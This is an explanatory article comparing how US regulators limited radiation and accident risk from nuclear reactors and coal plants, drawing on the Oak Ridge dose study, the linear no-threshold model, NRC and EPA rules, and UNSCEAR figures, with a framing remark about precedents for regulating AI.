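# Radiation and accident standards for nuclear power compared with those for coal, and what the gap implies for AI

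## What is being compared, and how is harm from radiation and smoke measured?

Nuclear and coal-fired power stations both put people nearby at some risk, but governments have regulated them very differently. In the United States, federal rules limit the radiation that neighbours receive from a working reactor to a small fraction of what they receive from nature, and licensing depends largely on accidents that may never happen. Coal plants have faced looser limits on smoke and none on radioactivity, although coal smoke has killed far more people than reactors have. Critics of nuclear regulation call this a double standard. Its defenders answer that a reactor accident can be far larger than any boiler accident. The argument also matters for artificial intelligence, another new technology whose feared worst case nobody has observed, because nuclear power is an obvious precedent for regulating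 it.

The simplest comparison is between a coal plant and a nuclear plant of 1,000 megawatts each, enough for several hundred thousand American homes. McBride, Moore and colleagues (1977), working at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, modelled such plants in *Radiological Impact of Airborne Effluents of Coal-Fired and Nuclear Power Plants*. They placed the coal plant and the reactors on the same hypothetical Midwestern site, with St. Louis weather and 3.5 million people living within 88.5 kilometres.

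The coal plant burns about 2.3 million tonnes of coal a year. At the industry's 1972 average ash content of 13.4 percent, that leaves about 310,000 tonnes of ash, and about 1 percent of it goes up the stack even with good filters. The smoke also carries sulphur and nitrogen oxides. Coal contains traces of uranium and thorium, so its ash is slightly radioactive. The reactor makes no smoke, but it gives off small amounts of radioactive gas in normal running and could give off much more in a severe accident. The public can therefore be harmed by routine radiation from either plant, by smoke from the coal plant, or by a large accident, which in practice means one at the reactor. Mining, fuel processing and waste add to the harm from both, but the Oak Ridge calculation leaves them out.

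### From a release to a radiation dose

The rem measures a person's radiation dose, weighted for the biological damage that different kinds of radiation do. Rules on public exposure mostly use the millirem (mrem), a thousandth of a rem. The international unit is the millisievert (mSv), which equals 100 mrem. Everyone receives some radiation from rocks, cosmic rays and their own body. McBride and colleagues used 130 mrem a year as the national average from these natural sources. Later estimates, which include the dose to the lungs from radon, are a few hundred mrem a year.

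Analysts calculate the dose from a plant's routine releases rather than measuring it in each person. They start with the quantity of each radioactive substance that leaves the plant, model how wind and rain spread it, and estimate how much people breathe in, eat or stand near. In the Oak Ridge model, food supplied most of the whole-body dose from every plant, because particles settle on pasture and vegetables, and growing crops absorb radioactive carbon from reactors.

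This gives two numbers. One is the dose to the most exposed individual, a hypothetical person who lives at the plant boundary and grows all their food there. For a pressurized-water reactor, the most common American type, it was 1.8 mrem a year. The other is the population dose, the sum of the doses that everyone receives, measured in person-rem (man-rem in older papers). If a thousand people each receive one mrem, the population dose is one person-rem. The reactor's population dose was 13 person-rem a year, an average of about 0.004 mrem for each of the 3.5 million people.

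### From a dose to a death

Estimating deaths from a radiation dose requires a rule for how risk depends on dose. Regulators use the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is free of risk. Much of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan, among whom cancer deaths rise roughly in proportion to dose. This pattern is visible down to about 10,000 mrem.

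Below that level, a small excess of cancers can't be distinguished from the ordinary cancer rate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, noted in 2026 that about 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, so a study would have to be enormous to detect a tiny addition. When the agency built its present rules on LNT in 1991, it called the choice a policy decision, made because nobody had convincing evidence of a threshold. Scientists and regulators still dispute whether the straight line holds at low doses.

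The conversion itself takes one multiplication. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most national rules follow, uses a rounded coefficient of 5 percent per sievert, or 5 fatal cancers for every 10,000 person-rem. For the model reactor:

13 person-rem a year × 0.0005 deaths per person-rem = 0.0065 expected deaths a year

That is one death for about every 150 years of operation. For comparison, the 3.5 million neighbours each receive 130 mrem a year from natural background radiation, or 455,000 person-rem in total. Under LNT, that yearly dose corresponds to about 230 deaths. If a fifth of the neighbours die of solid cancers from all causes, those cancers will eventually kill 700,000 people.

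A death of this kind is called statistical. No doctor could trace a patient's tumour to the reactor, and closing the plant would make no detectable difference to recorded deaths. The estimate depends entirely on the model, applied here to average doses more than two million times smaller than those at which the survivors' data are clear. The true number may be zero rather than 0.0065, but the difference hardly matters for a single plant. This is relevant to the argument about which plant emits more radiation.

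### From smoke to a death

Coal smoke kills mainly through PM2.5, airborne particles less than 2.5 micrometres across. They are small enough to reach deep into the lungs, and they raise death rates from heart disease, stroke and lung disease. Some of the PM2.5 is ash from the stack, but much of it forms in the air from sulphur dioxide, often far downwind.

Deaths from smoke are also estimated statistically. Epidemiologists follow large groups of people in dirtier and cleaner cities for years, adjust for smoking, income and other factors, and estimate how much the death rate rises with each extra microgram of particles per cubic metre of air. To estimate the deaths caused by a plant, analysts multiply that increase by the extra particles from the plant and by the number of deaths that would occur anyway.

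Suppose that death rates rise by 6 percent for each 10 micrograms, a round figure of the size that the large American studies have reported. Suppose also that a plant adds 0.1 microgram to the air that the same 3.5 million people breathe. At an ordinary death rate of 9 per 1,000, about 31,500 of them die each year, and the plant's share comes to

31,500 × 0.06 × (0.1 ÷ 10) ≈ 19 expected deaths a year

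The 0.1 microgram figure is an illustrative assumption, and real plants vary widely with their fuel, filters and location. Even if the figure is ten times too high, the result would still be hundreds of times the reactor's 0.0065.

On balance, the estimate of deaths from smoke is better established than the radiation estimate. The radiation estimate extrapolates from a relationship seen at high doses to very low ones. The smoke estimate uses a relationship seen in the air of ordinary cities, and one plant's small contribution adds to pollution levels that researchers have studied directly. The smoke estimate is still uncertain, because people in dirty cities differ from people in clean ones in ways that no adjustment fully removes, and some particles are probably more toxic than others.

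### Accidents

For accidents, analysts multiply the chance of a release by its consequences. In an example that also uses made-up inputs, an accident has a chance of 1 in 100,000 per year of operation and would give the surrounding population 10 million person-rem. Under LNT, that dose would eventually cause 5,000 deaths, so the expected toll is 0.05 deaths a year. This is several times the routine figure but still tiny compared with the toll from smoke. It is an odd average, because almost every year has no accident deaths and one very rare year has an accident that eventually kills thousands. One of the main disputes is whether a regulator should treat 0.05 expected deaths of this kind like any other 0.05 expected deaths.

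### The limits on routine releases

American radiation rules set dose limits and also require doses to be kept "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA) beneath those limits, taking cost and the state of technology into account. In 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA and keep the dose limits. The main figures for the public are in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), which is cited with the title number before the abbreviation and the part number after it.

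| Rule | Annual dose to a member of the public | Date | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 20, old general limit | 500 mrem | Before 1975; replaced in 1991 | All nuclear licensees |
| 10 CFR 50, Appendix I | 5 mrem from releases to air; 3 mrem from releases to water | 1975 | Each light-water reactor, as a design guide |
| 40 CFR 190 | 25 mrem; 75 mrem to the thyroid | 1977 | Uranium fuel cycle operations, reactors included |
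| 10 CFR 20, present general limit | 100 mrem (1 mSv) | 1991 | All nuclear licensees |
| Coal plants | No radiation limit | | |

The present general limit, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Dose limits for individual members of the public*, caps the dose that any one licensee may add to background radiation and medical exposure. The 25 mrem limit, from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards for normal operations*, is also binding. It covers planned releases from reactors and the plants that make and process their fuel, but excludes radon. Someone who received the full 25 mrem every year for 70 years would accumulate 1.75 rem and, by the coefficient above, have a lifetime risk of fatal cancer of about 1 in 1,100. This is the maximum individual risk, and it can look worrying even where the population dose implies almost no deaths.

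The smallest figures, those of Appendix I, put a number on what ALARA meant for a reactor and are not safety limits. The NRC's *Numerical Guides for Design Objectives and Limiting Conditions for Operation* stressed that they "are not radiation protection standards" and left the 500 mrem limit unchanged. The commissioners thought that any effects even at the older, far higher limits would be too rare to detect, though 5 mrem is often mistakenly quoted as the level above which the government considers a reactor dangerous.

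Appendix I also has a cost test that was meant to limit how far ALARA goes. Once a design meets the dose guides for individuals, the company must keep adding equipment to clean up its releases as long as each item costs less than $1,000 per person-rem it prevents within 50 miles. Published values for a person-rem then ranged from about $10 to $980, and the commissioners chose $1,000 as a cautious interim figure. At 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem, $1,000 per person-rem comes to $2 million per death avoided, in 1975 dollars.

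The test would have required little of the Oak Ridge reactor. Preventing its entire airborne whole-body dose was worth $13,000 a year, and preventing the thyroid dose, which the rule values separately, was worth about another $12,000. So if ALARA has imposed heavy costs on nuclear power, they probably did not come from this formula for routine emissions.

### How coal was regulated

Congress regulated coal differently. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets ambient air standards, which limit the concentration of a pollutant in outdoor air from all sources combined. The states then decide how much each existing plant must cut its emissions to meet them. The EPA also sets emission limits for new plants. Its 1971 limit for new coal-fired boilers was 0.1 pound of particles per million British thermal units of heat from the fuel, which McBride and colleagues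 equated with releasing about 1 percent of the ash.

Most of the industry released far more ash than that. The average plant in 1972 let out 8 percent of its ash, and some older ones much more. For a plant of the model's size, 8 percent is roughly 25,000 tonnes of fly ash a year, instead of roughly 3,000. These early rules also limited dust by total weight, regardless of particle size, and the EPA had no air standard for PM2.5 until 1997. Neither the air standards nor the limits on new plants mention radioactivity. A filter that catches ash also catches most of the uranium and thorium in it, but no rule limits a neighbour's exposure to them.

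### Three gaps that are often run together

People who complain of a double standard may mean any of three gaps, and evidence that one exists does not show that the others do.

The law limits the routine radiation dose from a reactor but not from a coal stack, even though the Oak Ridge calculation put the two doses within the same order of magnitude. This is the clearest inconsistency, because radiation from both plants does the same kind of harm and is measured in the same units, but it is also the least important for public health. Applying the reactor rules to coal's radioactivity, or abolishing them for reactors, would change the expected death toll from a well-filtered plant by about a hundredth of a death a year.

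The gap in total health burden is far larger, and it comes from smoke. A popular version of the argument holds that coal plants emit more radiation than nuclear plants and kill more people, which wrongly implies that the radiation causes the deaths. A fair comparison covers how much risk each set of rules leaves in place, whatever its cause, and how much regulators would make each industry spend to prevent one more death.

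Tolerated accident risk is harder to compare because coal has few equivalent standards. Since 1986, the NRC has had published goals for how small the risk from reactor accidents should be. No regulator has had to write such goals for a coal boiler, because a boiler accident cannot force a city to evacuate. Someone could think the limits on routine radiation are far too strict and still think the accident rules are about right or too weak.

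The literature contains two competing explanations for the gaps. One is that reactors warranted stricter treatment because a single accident could be catastrophic. The other is that regulators and the public held a new technology to a standard they had never applied to an old, familiar one.

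## Does a coal plant release more radiation than a nuclear plant?

Whether a coal plant releases more radiation than a nuclear plant depends on whether one measures the radioactivity released or the dose people receive. In normal operation, a reactor releases thousands of times more radioactivity than a coal plant, but most of it is gas that drifts away and does little harm. People living near either plant receive a tiny dose, which is about the same for both and often somewhat larger near the coal plant.

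McBride and colleagues assumed that their model coal plant burned coal with 1 part per million (ppm) of uranium and 2 ppm of thorium, which they judged typical from data on 799 American samples. With 1 percent of the ash escaping, the plant released 23 kilograms of uranium and 46 kilograms of thorium a year, along with the radium, lead and polonium that form as those metals decay. The plant's releases totaled a little over 1 curie, most of it radon gas. A curie is a unit of radioactivity equal to 37 billion atomic decays a second. The pressurized-water reactor released about 14,000 curies.

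Nearly all of those 14,000 curies are xenon or tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Xenon hardly reacts with anything in the body, and the main kind loses half its radioactivity every five days. Radium from coal ash falls on fields and gets into food, and it lodges in bone because it behaves chemically like calcium. A curie of radium therefore does far more damage than a curie of xenon.

Worldwide totals for about 1980 show the same pattern. Jaworowski estimated in *Natural and man-made radionuclides in the global atmosphere* that nuclear power released 17 times as much radon into the air as coal did, and far more tritium, but that coal released about 100 times as much uranium and nearly 50 times as much radium as nuclear power did.

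### What the Oak Ridge study found

McBride and colleagues calculated doses to the whole body and to each organ for coal stacks between 50 and 300 metres high. The lower population doses for coal in the table are for the taller stacks, which spread the ash more widely.

| Annual dose | Coal plant | Boiling-water reactor | Pressurized-water reactor | Reactor design guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed person, whole body (mrem) | 1.9 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 5 |
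| Most exposed person, bone (mrem) | 18.2 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 15 |
| Most exposed person, thyroid (mrem) | 1.9 | 36.9 | 3.8 | 15 |
| Population, whole body (person-rem) | 18–23 | 13 | 13 | None |
| Population, bone (person-rem) | 180–249 | 21 | 20 | None |

For the most exposed neighbour, the whole-body dose from the coal plant is nearly the same as from the pressurized-water reactor and less than half that from the boiling-water reactor. Coal compares worse on population dose, because much of what a reactor releases is short-lived gas that decays before it travels far, while the radium in coal ash loses almost none of its radioactivity by the time it has travelled 80 kilometres.

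Of the coal plant's doses, only the dose to bone exceeded the design guides for reactors. The boiling-water reactor's dose to the thyroid exceeded the guide because the calculation included a dairy cow at the plant boundary all year, and radioactive iodine passes into milk. A company building a real reactor would have had to lower that dose by trapping more iodine or choosing a site farther from pasture.

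The model coal plant was also unusually clean for its time. McBride and colleagues estimated the dose from a dirtier plant by multiplying the model plant's dose by the percentage of ash that the dirtier plant released. At the 1972 average of 8 percent, the most exposed neighbour of a plant this size would receive about 15 mrem to the whole body and 146 mrem to bone. The whole-body dose is three times the reactor design guide. The bone dose is nearly six times the binding 25 mrem limit that the EPA set for reactors in 1977, which covers every organ except the thyroid. Any double standard on radiation itself would have been at these dirtier plants.

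### How much depends on the assumptions

The ranking depends largely on where people get their food. The model assumes that everyone eats only food grown where they live, which most Americans don't do. This makes coal look worse relative to the reactors, because food accounts for about 94 percent of the coal plant's whole-body population dose, most of it from radium. For the reactors, the share is 67 to 76 percent, mainly from radioactive carbon, and much of the rest comes from external exposure to the gas as it passes.

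If none of the food is local, the coal plant's population dose falls from 21 person-rem (with a 100-metre stack) to 1.2. The reactors' doses fall only to 3.1 and 4.3, so they are higher than coal's. Based on interpolation between the cases that McBride and colleagues published, coal's dose exceeds the pressurized-water reactor's once people get about a fifth of their food locally, and the boiling-water reactor's at a little under 30 percent. Coal gives the larger bone dose regardless of how much food is local. The model also treats all the radioactive material as soluble, which probably overstates coal's dose further, since fly ash consists mostly of tiny glass spheres.

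Other assumptions favour coal. A few very rich deposits pull the average for the 799 samples up to 1.8 ppm of uranium and 4.7 ppm of thorium. McBride and colleagues gave a formula for adjusting the dose, in which uranium and its decay products account for 77 percent of the original whole-body figure and thorium and its products for 23 percent:

21 × (1.8 × 0.77 + 4.7 ÷ 2 × 0.23) ≈ 40 person-rem a year

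So average coal, rather than typical coal, roughly doubles the dose.

Filters also catch some radioactive elements less well than ash. Tadmor (1986), in *Radioactivity From Coal-Fired Power Plants*, reviewed the evidence that these elements vaporise in the furnace and condense mostly on the smallest particles, which are the hardest to trap. Particles of about 2 micrometres held 2.8 times as much uranium as the mineral matter of the original coal, and 4.8 times as much radioactive lead. Tadmor calculated that up to 71 percent of the radioactive lead in the escaping ash may have condensed after the smoke passed the filter. A plant that releases 1 percent of its ash may therefore release well over 1 percent of its radioactive lead.

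Burning coal does slightly reduce one source of radiation exposure. Coal is so old that its radioactive carbon has decayed away, so the carbon dioxide from burning it dilutes the natural radioactive carbon in the air. Tadmor found that this offsets between 3 and 16 percent of the dose from the ash.

After comparing the published studies, Tadmor took 200 to 400 person-rem a year as representative of a modern coal plant with good filters, which is ten to twenty times the Oak Ridge figure. Field measurements had not settled the matter. Radium in the air downwind of one Alabama plant was about 50 times the normal background, while the calculated level for Japanese plants with very good filters was about 1/200 of the background. Because the results vary so widely, the exact ratio between coal and nuclear in any one study is unreliable.

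### What the study left out

McBride and colleagues compared only what the two kinds of plant release into the air. They left out mining, fuel processing, waste, reprocessing (the chemical treatment of used fuel to recover uranium and plutonium), discharges to water, and accidents. They also left out most of the coal's radioactivity, which is in the 99 percent of the ash that does not go up the stack.

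Later work on that ash is fairly reassuring. *Assessment of Radioactive Elements in Coal Combustion Products* (Roy, 2014), a review for the electricity industry's research institute, reported uranium levels in American fly ash about three to five times those in ordinary soil. Independent measurements the following year agreed, finding ash up to five times as radioactive as soil (Society of Environmental Journalists, *Coal Ash Contains Radioactive Contaminants*, 2015). In laboratory tests under ordinary conditions, less than 1 percent of the uranium and thorium dissolved. Studies of people working on ash landfills, ponds and road embankments put their extra dose at no more than a tenth of natural background, or about 30 mrem a year.

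Ash in buildings may expose people to more radiation than ash in the air, because builders use a good deal of it in concrete and cinder blocks and people spend most of their lives indoors. *Nuclear proliferation through coal burning* (Aubrecht, 2003) cites a maximum dose of 12 mrem a year from such materials, about six times the dose to a neighbour at the Oak Ridge coal plant's fence. Roy thought the risk insignificant, partly because dense concrete holds in most of the radon.

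Omissions on the nuclear side can reverse the result. Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament, reports a minister's official estimates for the United Kingdom. Nuclear electricity gave the public 5,000 person-rem a year and coal gave 500, although coal supplied far more of the country's power. The minister did not explain the difference. The most likely cause is that Britain reprocessed its used fuel at Sellafield, which discharged radioactive waste into the Irish Sea. American power companies did not reprocess theirs, so the British ranking doesn't apply to the United States.

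### Where "100 times more radioactive" comes from

A popular claim holds that coal plants release 100 times as much radiation as nuclear plants. The usual source is *Coal Combustion* (1993), an article by Alex Gabbard in ORNL Review, the Oak Ridge laboratory's magazine. Gabbard used figures from the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, an American advisory body, which gave 490 person-rem a year from a 1,000-megawatt coal plant and 4.8 from a nuclear plant of the same size, a ratio of about 100.

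But 4.8 person-rem is the dose from the reactor alone. Gabbard gives 136 person-rem for the whole nuclear fuel cycle, from mine to waste, which brings the ratio below 4. He had no matching figure for coal mining and ash disposal, so the comparison still doesn't cover the same stages for both fuels.

The article also describes a typical coal plant as "releasing" 5.2 tons of uranium a year. That is all the uranium in the 4 million tons of coal the plant burns. By Gabbard's own account, only about 1 percent of the uranium reaches the air, and the rest stays in the ash.

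Scientific American's *Coal Ash Is More Radioactive Than Nuclear Waste* brought the number to a much larger audience in 2007. The original version wrongly stated that coal waste contains up to 100 times more radiation than nuclear waste. Even ten years after leaving the reactor, used fuel is billions of times more radioactive than the same weight of ash.

In December 2008 the editors changed the sentence to compare the radiation that fly ash carries into the surroundings with that from a nuclear plant producing the same amount of energy. They left the headline unchanged. Their defence was that, ounce for ounce, ash delivers more radiation than shielded nuclear waste, but this is true only because of the shielding.

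The corrected sentence is still hard to support. The editors credited it to an Oak Ridge official, Dana Christensen, and to the version of the McBride study published in *Science* in 1978, *Radiological impact of airborne effluents of coal and nuclear plants*. Its abstract says only that the population doses from coal are "typically higher". In the article's own figures from that study, the bone dose is 18 mrem near a coal plant and 3 to 6 mrem near the reactors. By Christensen's estimates of personal risk, also in the article, coal is 10 to 100 times worse. The Oak Ridge model can produce a factor of 100, but only with much dirtier smoke than it assumed or coal much richer in radioactive elements.

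Aubrecht's talk has a related error. He compared the radioactivity from American coal plants in 1982 with the release from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, and found coal's figure 155 times as large. His coal figure includes all the radioactivity in the coal, even what stays in the ash. His accident figure matches the roughly 17 curies of radioactive iodine that escaped and omits the millions of curies of xenon and krypton that escaped with it.

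### The United Nations comparison

The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) published the best recent comparison in 2017, using data for 2010. It applied one method to every way of making electricity and counted the whole chain for each, including mining. As the UN Information Service reported in *New UN study assesses radiation exposure from electricity generation technologies* (2017), coal accounted for more than half of the public's radiation dose from electricity generation worldwide, and nuclear power contributed less than a fifth as much.

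Much of that gap exists because coal made about three times as much electricity. World Nuclear News' *UNSCEAR studies radiation exposure from electricity* gives the doses for equal amounts of electricity. For each gigawatt-year, somewhat more than a 1,000-megawatt plant produces in a year, coal gave the public 70 to 140 person-rem, depending on the age of the plant, and nuclear gave 43. Given the uncertainties, the committee called these about the same. Almost half of the nuclear dose comes from uranium mining and milling, according to Radiation Dosimetry, so the dose from the reactor alone would be lower.

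The result also depends on how far into the future one counts. Some substances from the nuclear fuel cycle, such as radioactive carbon, last for thousands of years and spread around the world. Over several centuries, the tiny doses they give to everyone add up to a larger public dose from nuclear power than from coal. But if workers are included, coal has the larger total even over 500 years, because coal mining exposes a very large number of workers to radon.

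All these figures are for normal operation. UNSCEAR estimated that the population dose from serious reactor accidents is many orders of magnitude higher than the dose from a year of routine releases. Comparing routine releases therefore cannot show that nuclear power exposes people to less radiation overall.

Better filters have brought ordinary coal plants closer to the Oak Ridge model. The EPA now puts the share of fly ash that escapes at 1 percent, down from an American average of 8 percent in 1972. In Tadmor's review, plants with modern filters released about a tenth as much radioactivity as older ones. The European Nuclear Society's *radiation exposure power plants* lists the highest yearly dose near a plant as 0.1 to 0.4 mrem for hard coal and 0.01 to 0.5 mrem for nuclear, so the coal range falls within the nuclear range.

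### What the doses mean in deaths

Under LNT, at 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem, each of these estimates implies that radiation from a large plant would cause a small fraction of a death a year.

| Estimate | Coal (person-rem a year) | Nuclear (person-rem a year) | Expected deaths a year, coal | Expected deaths a year, nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McBride and colleagues, releases to air only | 18–23 | 13 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
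| Tadmor, releases to air only | 200–400 | Not estimated | 0.1–0.2 | Not estimated |
| Advisory council figures in ORNL Review | 490 | 4.8 (reactor); 136 (whole fuel cycle) | 0.25 | 0.002; 0.07 |
| UNSCEAR, whole chain, per gigawatt-year | 70–140 | 43 | 0.04–0.07 | 0.02 |

Tadmor expected one fatal cancer every 25 to 50 years. He used a risk per unit of dose about a fifth of today's, so the present coefficient gives one every 5 to 10 years. The large bone dose in the Oak Ridge study changes little. Treating all 225 person-rem to bone (with the 100-metre stack) as a whole-body dose greatly exaggerates the danger, but still gives 0.11 deaths a year.

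UNSCEAR's worldwide totals for 2010 correspond to between 34 and 70 eventual deaths from a year of coal power and 6 or 7 from a year of nuclear power. *What if Chernobyl had been a coal burning power plant* (Anthropocene Institute, 2026) quotes the committee's warning against this kind of calculation, which says it is "inappropriate to use collective effective dose for risk projections" because the uncertainties at very small doses are too great. The estimates are still useful as a rough guide to scale.

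Doses this small would have justified very little spending on radiation control at a coal plant. By the $1,000 per person-rem test that the NRC applied to reactors, removing the model coal plant's entire whole-body dose was worth about $21,000 a year, or about $170,000 a year at a plant that released 8 percent of its ash. The reason for better filters was the harm from smoke. Even the highest radiation estimate in the table, 0.25 deaths a year, is about an eightieth of the 19 deaths in the earlier smoke example. According to Scientific American, McBride and colleagues stressed that coal's sulphur and nitrogen oxides were a greater danger to health than its radiation.

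## Why did the United States limit radioactive emissions from reactors but not from coal boilers?

Jurisdiction is part of the reason. The Atomic Energy Act gives the federal government control over reactors and over concentrated uranium and thorium. Ore falls under the Act only if those two metals make up at least 0.05 percent of its weight, or 500 parts per million. American coal averages less than 10 parts per million of the two combined, so coal plants never needed a nuclear licence, and the dose limits for licensees never applied to them.

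The Clean Air Act covers radioactive emissions from both coal boilers and nuclear facilities. In 1977 Congress told the EPA to decide whether radioactive air pollution endangers public health, and the agency spent most of the next twelve years considering rules for every industry that emits radioactive material. It judged coal boilers and nuclear facilities by the same method but set a limit only for the nuclear facilities, although it estimated that radioactive emissions from coal boilers caused eight times as many deaths as those from nuclear facilities.

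### From the listing to the final rule

In December 1979 the EPA listed radionuclides as a hazardous air pollutant. The listing required it either to set limits with "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health" or to find that radionuclides were not hazardous. In April 1983 it proposed limits for four groups of sources: the Department of Energy's weapons and research sites, other users of radioactive material (such as hospitals and laboratories), underground uranium mines, and plants that extract phosphorus from phosphate rock, which is rich in uranium.

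At this stage, the EPA proposed to leave both coal boilers and the uranium fuel cycle, including power reactors, out of its Clean Air Act standards. It proposed leaving out the fuel cycle because it thought the existing 25 mrem limit protected people living nearby well enough.

The Sierra Club sued the EPA in 1984 to force it to finish the limits it had proposed. The EPA withdrew the proposals that October, arguing that existing practice was already safe, and in December a federal court in California held it in contempt. The agency issued limits in 1985. The Sierra Club, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) then challenged several of them, along with the decisions to leave out coal and the fuel cycle.

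In July 1987 a federal appeals court held, in a separate case about vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, that the EPA had wrongly considered cost before deciding what level of risk was safe. The agency had made its radionuclide decisions in much the same way, so it asked the court to send them back. It published a new proposal, *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants; Regulation of Radionuclides* (1989), in March 1989 and the final rule, *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants; Radionuclides* (1989), on 15 December.

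### Acceptable risk and an ample margin of safety

Following the vinyl chloride ruling, the EPA made two decisions about each kind of source. It first decided whether the risk was acceptable, considering only health. It presumed the risk was acceptable if the most exposed person's added lifetime risk of fatal cancer was no more than about 1 in 10,000, assuming that person lived in the same place for 70 years. It also weighed the expected number of deaths, the number of people at each level of risk and the quality of the evidence. A source with an unacceptable risk had to cut its emissions regardless of the cost.

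The agency then decided what limit would give an ample margin of safety. At this step it could consider cost and technical feasibility as well as health. It aimed to bring as many people as possible below a risk of 1 in a million, but it could stop where further controls would cost a great deal and prevent very few deaths.

The EPA estimated that a dose of 3 mrem a year over a lifetime carries a risk of 1 in 10,000. It put the risk from all natural background radiation, including indoor radon, at about 1 in 100. Several industries argued that their emissions were trivial by comparison. The EPA replied that background radiation was irrelevant because only the risk added by a particular activity mattered.

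Before settling on the 1 in 10,000 presumption, the EPA had proposed four possible tests of acceptable risk in March. Coal boilers passed three of them: a case-by-case judgement, a cap of 1 in 10,000 on individual risk and, narrowly, a cap of one death a year for each category of source. They failed the fourth, a cap of 1 in a million on individual risk, which would have forced the owners of existing coal boilers to fit better filters whatever the cost. The final policy drew on all four tests but kept 1 in 10,000 as the benchmark.

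### What the agency found

The EPA assessed twelve kinds of source. The table gives the six that are most useful for comparison, in order of expected deaths.

| Source | Maximum individual risk (per 10,000) | Expected deaths a year | Decision in 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphogypsum stacks (fertiliser waste) | 0.9 | 0.95 | Limit slightly above existing emissions |
| Coal-fired boilers | 0.25 | 0.8 | No limit |
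| Underground uranium mines | 44 | 0.79 | 10 mrem a year; 9 of 15 mines had to cut |
| Uranium fuel-cycle facilities | 1.5 | 0.1 | 10 mrem a year, set at existing emissions |
| Elemental phosphorus plants | 5.7 | 0.07 | Limit cut from 21 curies of polonium a year to 2 |
| Surface uranium mines | 0.5 | 0.03 | No limit |

The fuel-cycle category covers about 135 uranium mills, conversion plants, fuel factories and power reactors. Reactors caused most of the 0.1 deaths a year, but the risk of 1.5 in 10,000 comes from a uranium mill. Fewer than a hundred people in the country had a risk above 1 in 10,000 from any of these facilities.

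Coal had more expected deaths because its emissions reached nearly everyone. The EPA counted more than 1,500 large boilers and assumed that the whole population lived within 80 kilometres of at least one. Almost all the expected deaths were among people whose own risk was below 1 in a million. The EPA counted this in coal's favour, calling the risk "very evenly and equitably distributed". Spreading deaths over more people does not reduce their number, although there is a case for protecting people who bear an unusual share of a risk. A test that starts with the most exposed person favours many scattered sources over a few concentrated ones.

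It's hard to find a simple bias against nuclear power in these decisions. The agency set no limits for surface uranium mines or planned nuclear waste repositories, and it ordered cuts at phosphorus plants, which have nothing to do with nuclear power. It was also lenient towards the nuclear fuel cycle, calling a risk of 1.5 in 10,000 "essentially equivalent" to 1 in 10,000 and accepting 3 in 10,000 for underground uranium mines on the same reasoning. Coal boilers didn't need this leniency because their estimated risk was no higher than 1 in 10,000.

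### What each limit would have cost

The nuclear limit required almost nothing new. The EPA set it at 10 mrem a year because the most polluting facility, a uranium mill, was already at about that level. The agency expected no changes at reactors. It rejected a stricter limit of 1 mrem, which would have prevented less than one death a century. The EPA said the 10 mrem limit was meant to stop emissions from rising and to make the larger emitters report each year.

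For coal, the EPA compared having no limit with only one alternative, which was far more demanding. Every existing utility boiler would have had to meet the particle standard for new ones. Owners would have fitted electrostatic precipitators, which give ash an electric charge and collect it on metal plates. The equipment would have cost $13 billion to install, or $4.4 billion a year once the agency spread out the capital cost, and would have prevented an estimated 0.2 cancer deaths a year:

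$4.4 billion ÷ 0.2 = $22 billion per death avoided

A similar retrofit of industrial boilers would have cost $1.7 billion and also prevented 0.2 deaths a year, or $8.5 billion per death prevented. The NRC's test for reactor equipment implied about $2 million per death prevented, in 1975 dollars. The EPA declined to tighten the limit on the Department of Energy's sites when doing so would have cost $200,000 and prevented 0.03 deaths a year, or about $7 million per death prevented. Refusing the boiler retrofit would have been an easy decision if radiation had been the only harm from coal smoke.

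But the EPA could have given coal the same kind of limit as it gave the fuel cycle, a cap near existing emissions. Its maximum individual risk for coal, 2.5 in 100,000, corresponds to a dose of about 0.75 mrem a year:

3 mrem × (2.5 in 100,000 ÷ 1 in 10,000) = 0.75 mrem

The dose from a typical coal plant was less than a tenth of the 10 mrem limit for nuclear facilities. Under the nuclear rule, operators whose emissions gave nobody more than a tenth of the limit did not have to report. Extending the limit to coal would therefore have changed very little, because the typical plant would have complied with no new filter and little paperwork.

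A 10 mrem cap might still have affected a few old, unusually dirty boilers. The EPA admitted that it had not examined all 1,500 boilers, and the Oak Ridge method described earlier gives about 15 mrem a year for a large plant with 1972 filters. The EPA argued against any limit because new boilers had to meet the particle standard anyway, so emissions would fall as they replaced old ones. This was a weak assurance for people living near existing boilers, many of which ran for decades more.

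### Deaths per unit of electricity

The comparison of 0.8 deaths with 0.1 also exaggerates the difference between coal power and nuclear power. Half of coal's 0.8 came from industrial boilers, which mostly supply factories with heat and steam. Utility boilers accounted for 0.4. Coal also supplied much more electricity. In 1989 American utilities generated about 1,550 terawatt-hours from coal and 530 from nuclear power. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.)

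Coal: 0.4 ÷ 1,550 = 0.00026 deaths per terawatt-hour

Nuclear: 0.1 ÷ 530 = 0.00019 deaths per terawatt-hour

The ratio falls from 8 to about 1.4, which is too small to mean much, because the EPA estimated coal's toll from a few typical boilers placed on model sites and used standard populations around the reactors. The absolute numbers are even less certain, because the EPA thought its estimate of cancers per unit of dose could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Coal's figure amounts to one death for about every 3,900 terawatt-hours, more than the country generated in 1989.

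Mining reverses the order. The fuel-cycle figure leaves out radon from uranium mines, which the agency treated as a separate category. Fans blow radon out of underground mines to protect the miners, and people living nearby then breathe it. Adding the 0.79 deaths from those mines gives

(0.1 + 0.79) ÷ 530 = 0.0017 deaths per terawatt-hour

which is more than six times coal's figure. The EPA expected the new limit on mines to bring their toll down to 0.24 a year or less. At 0.24, the nuclear total would be about 0.0006 per terawatt-hour, or two and a half times coal's.

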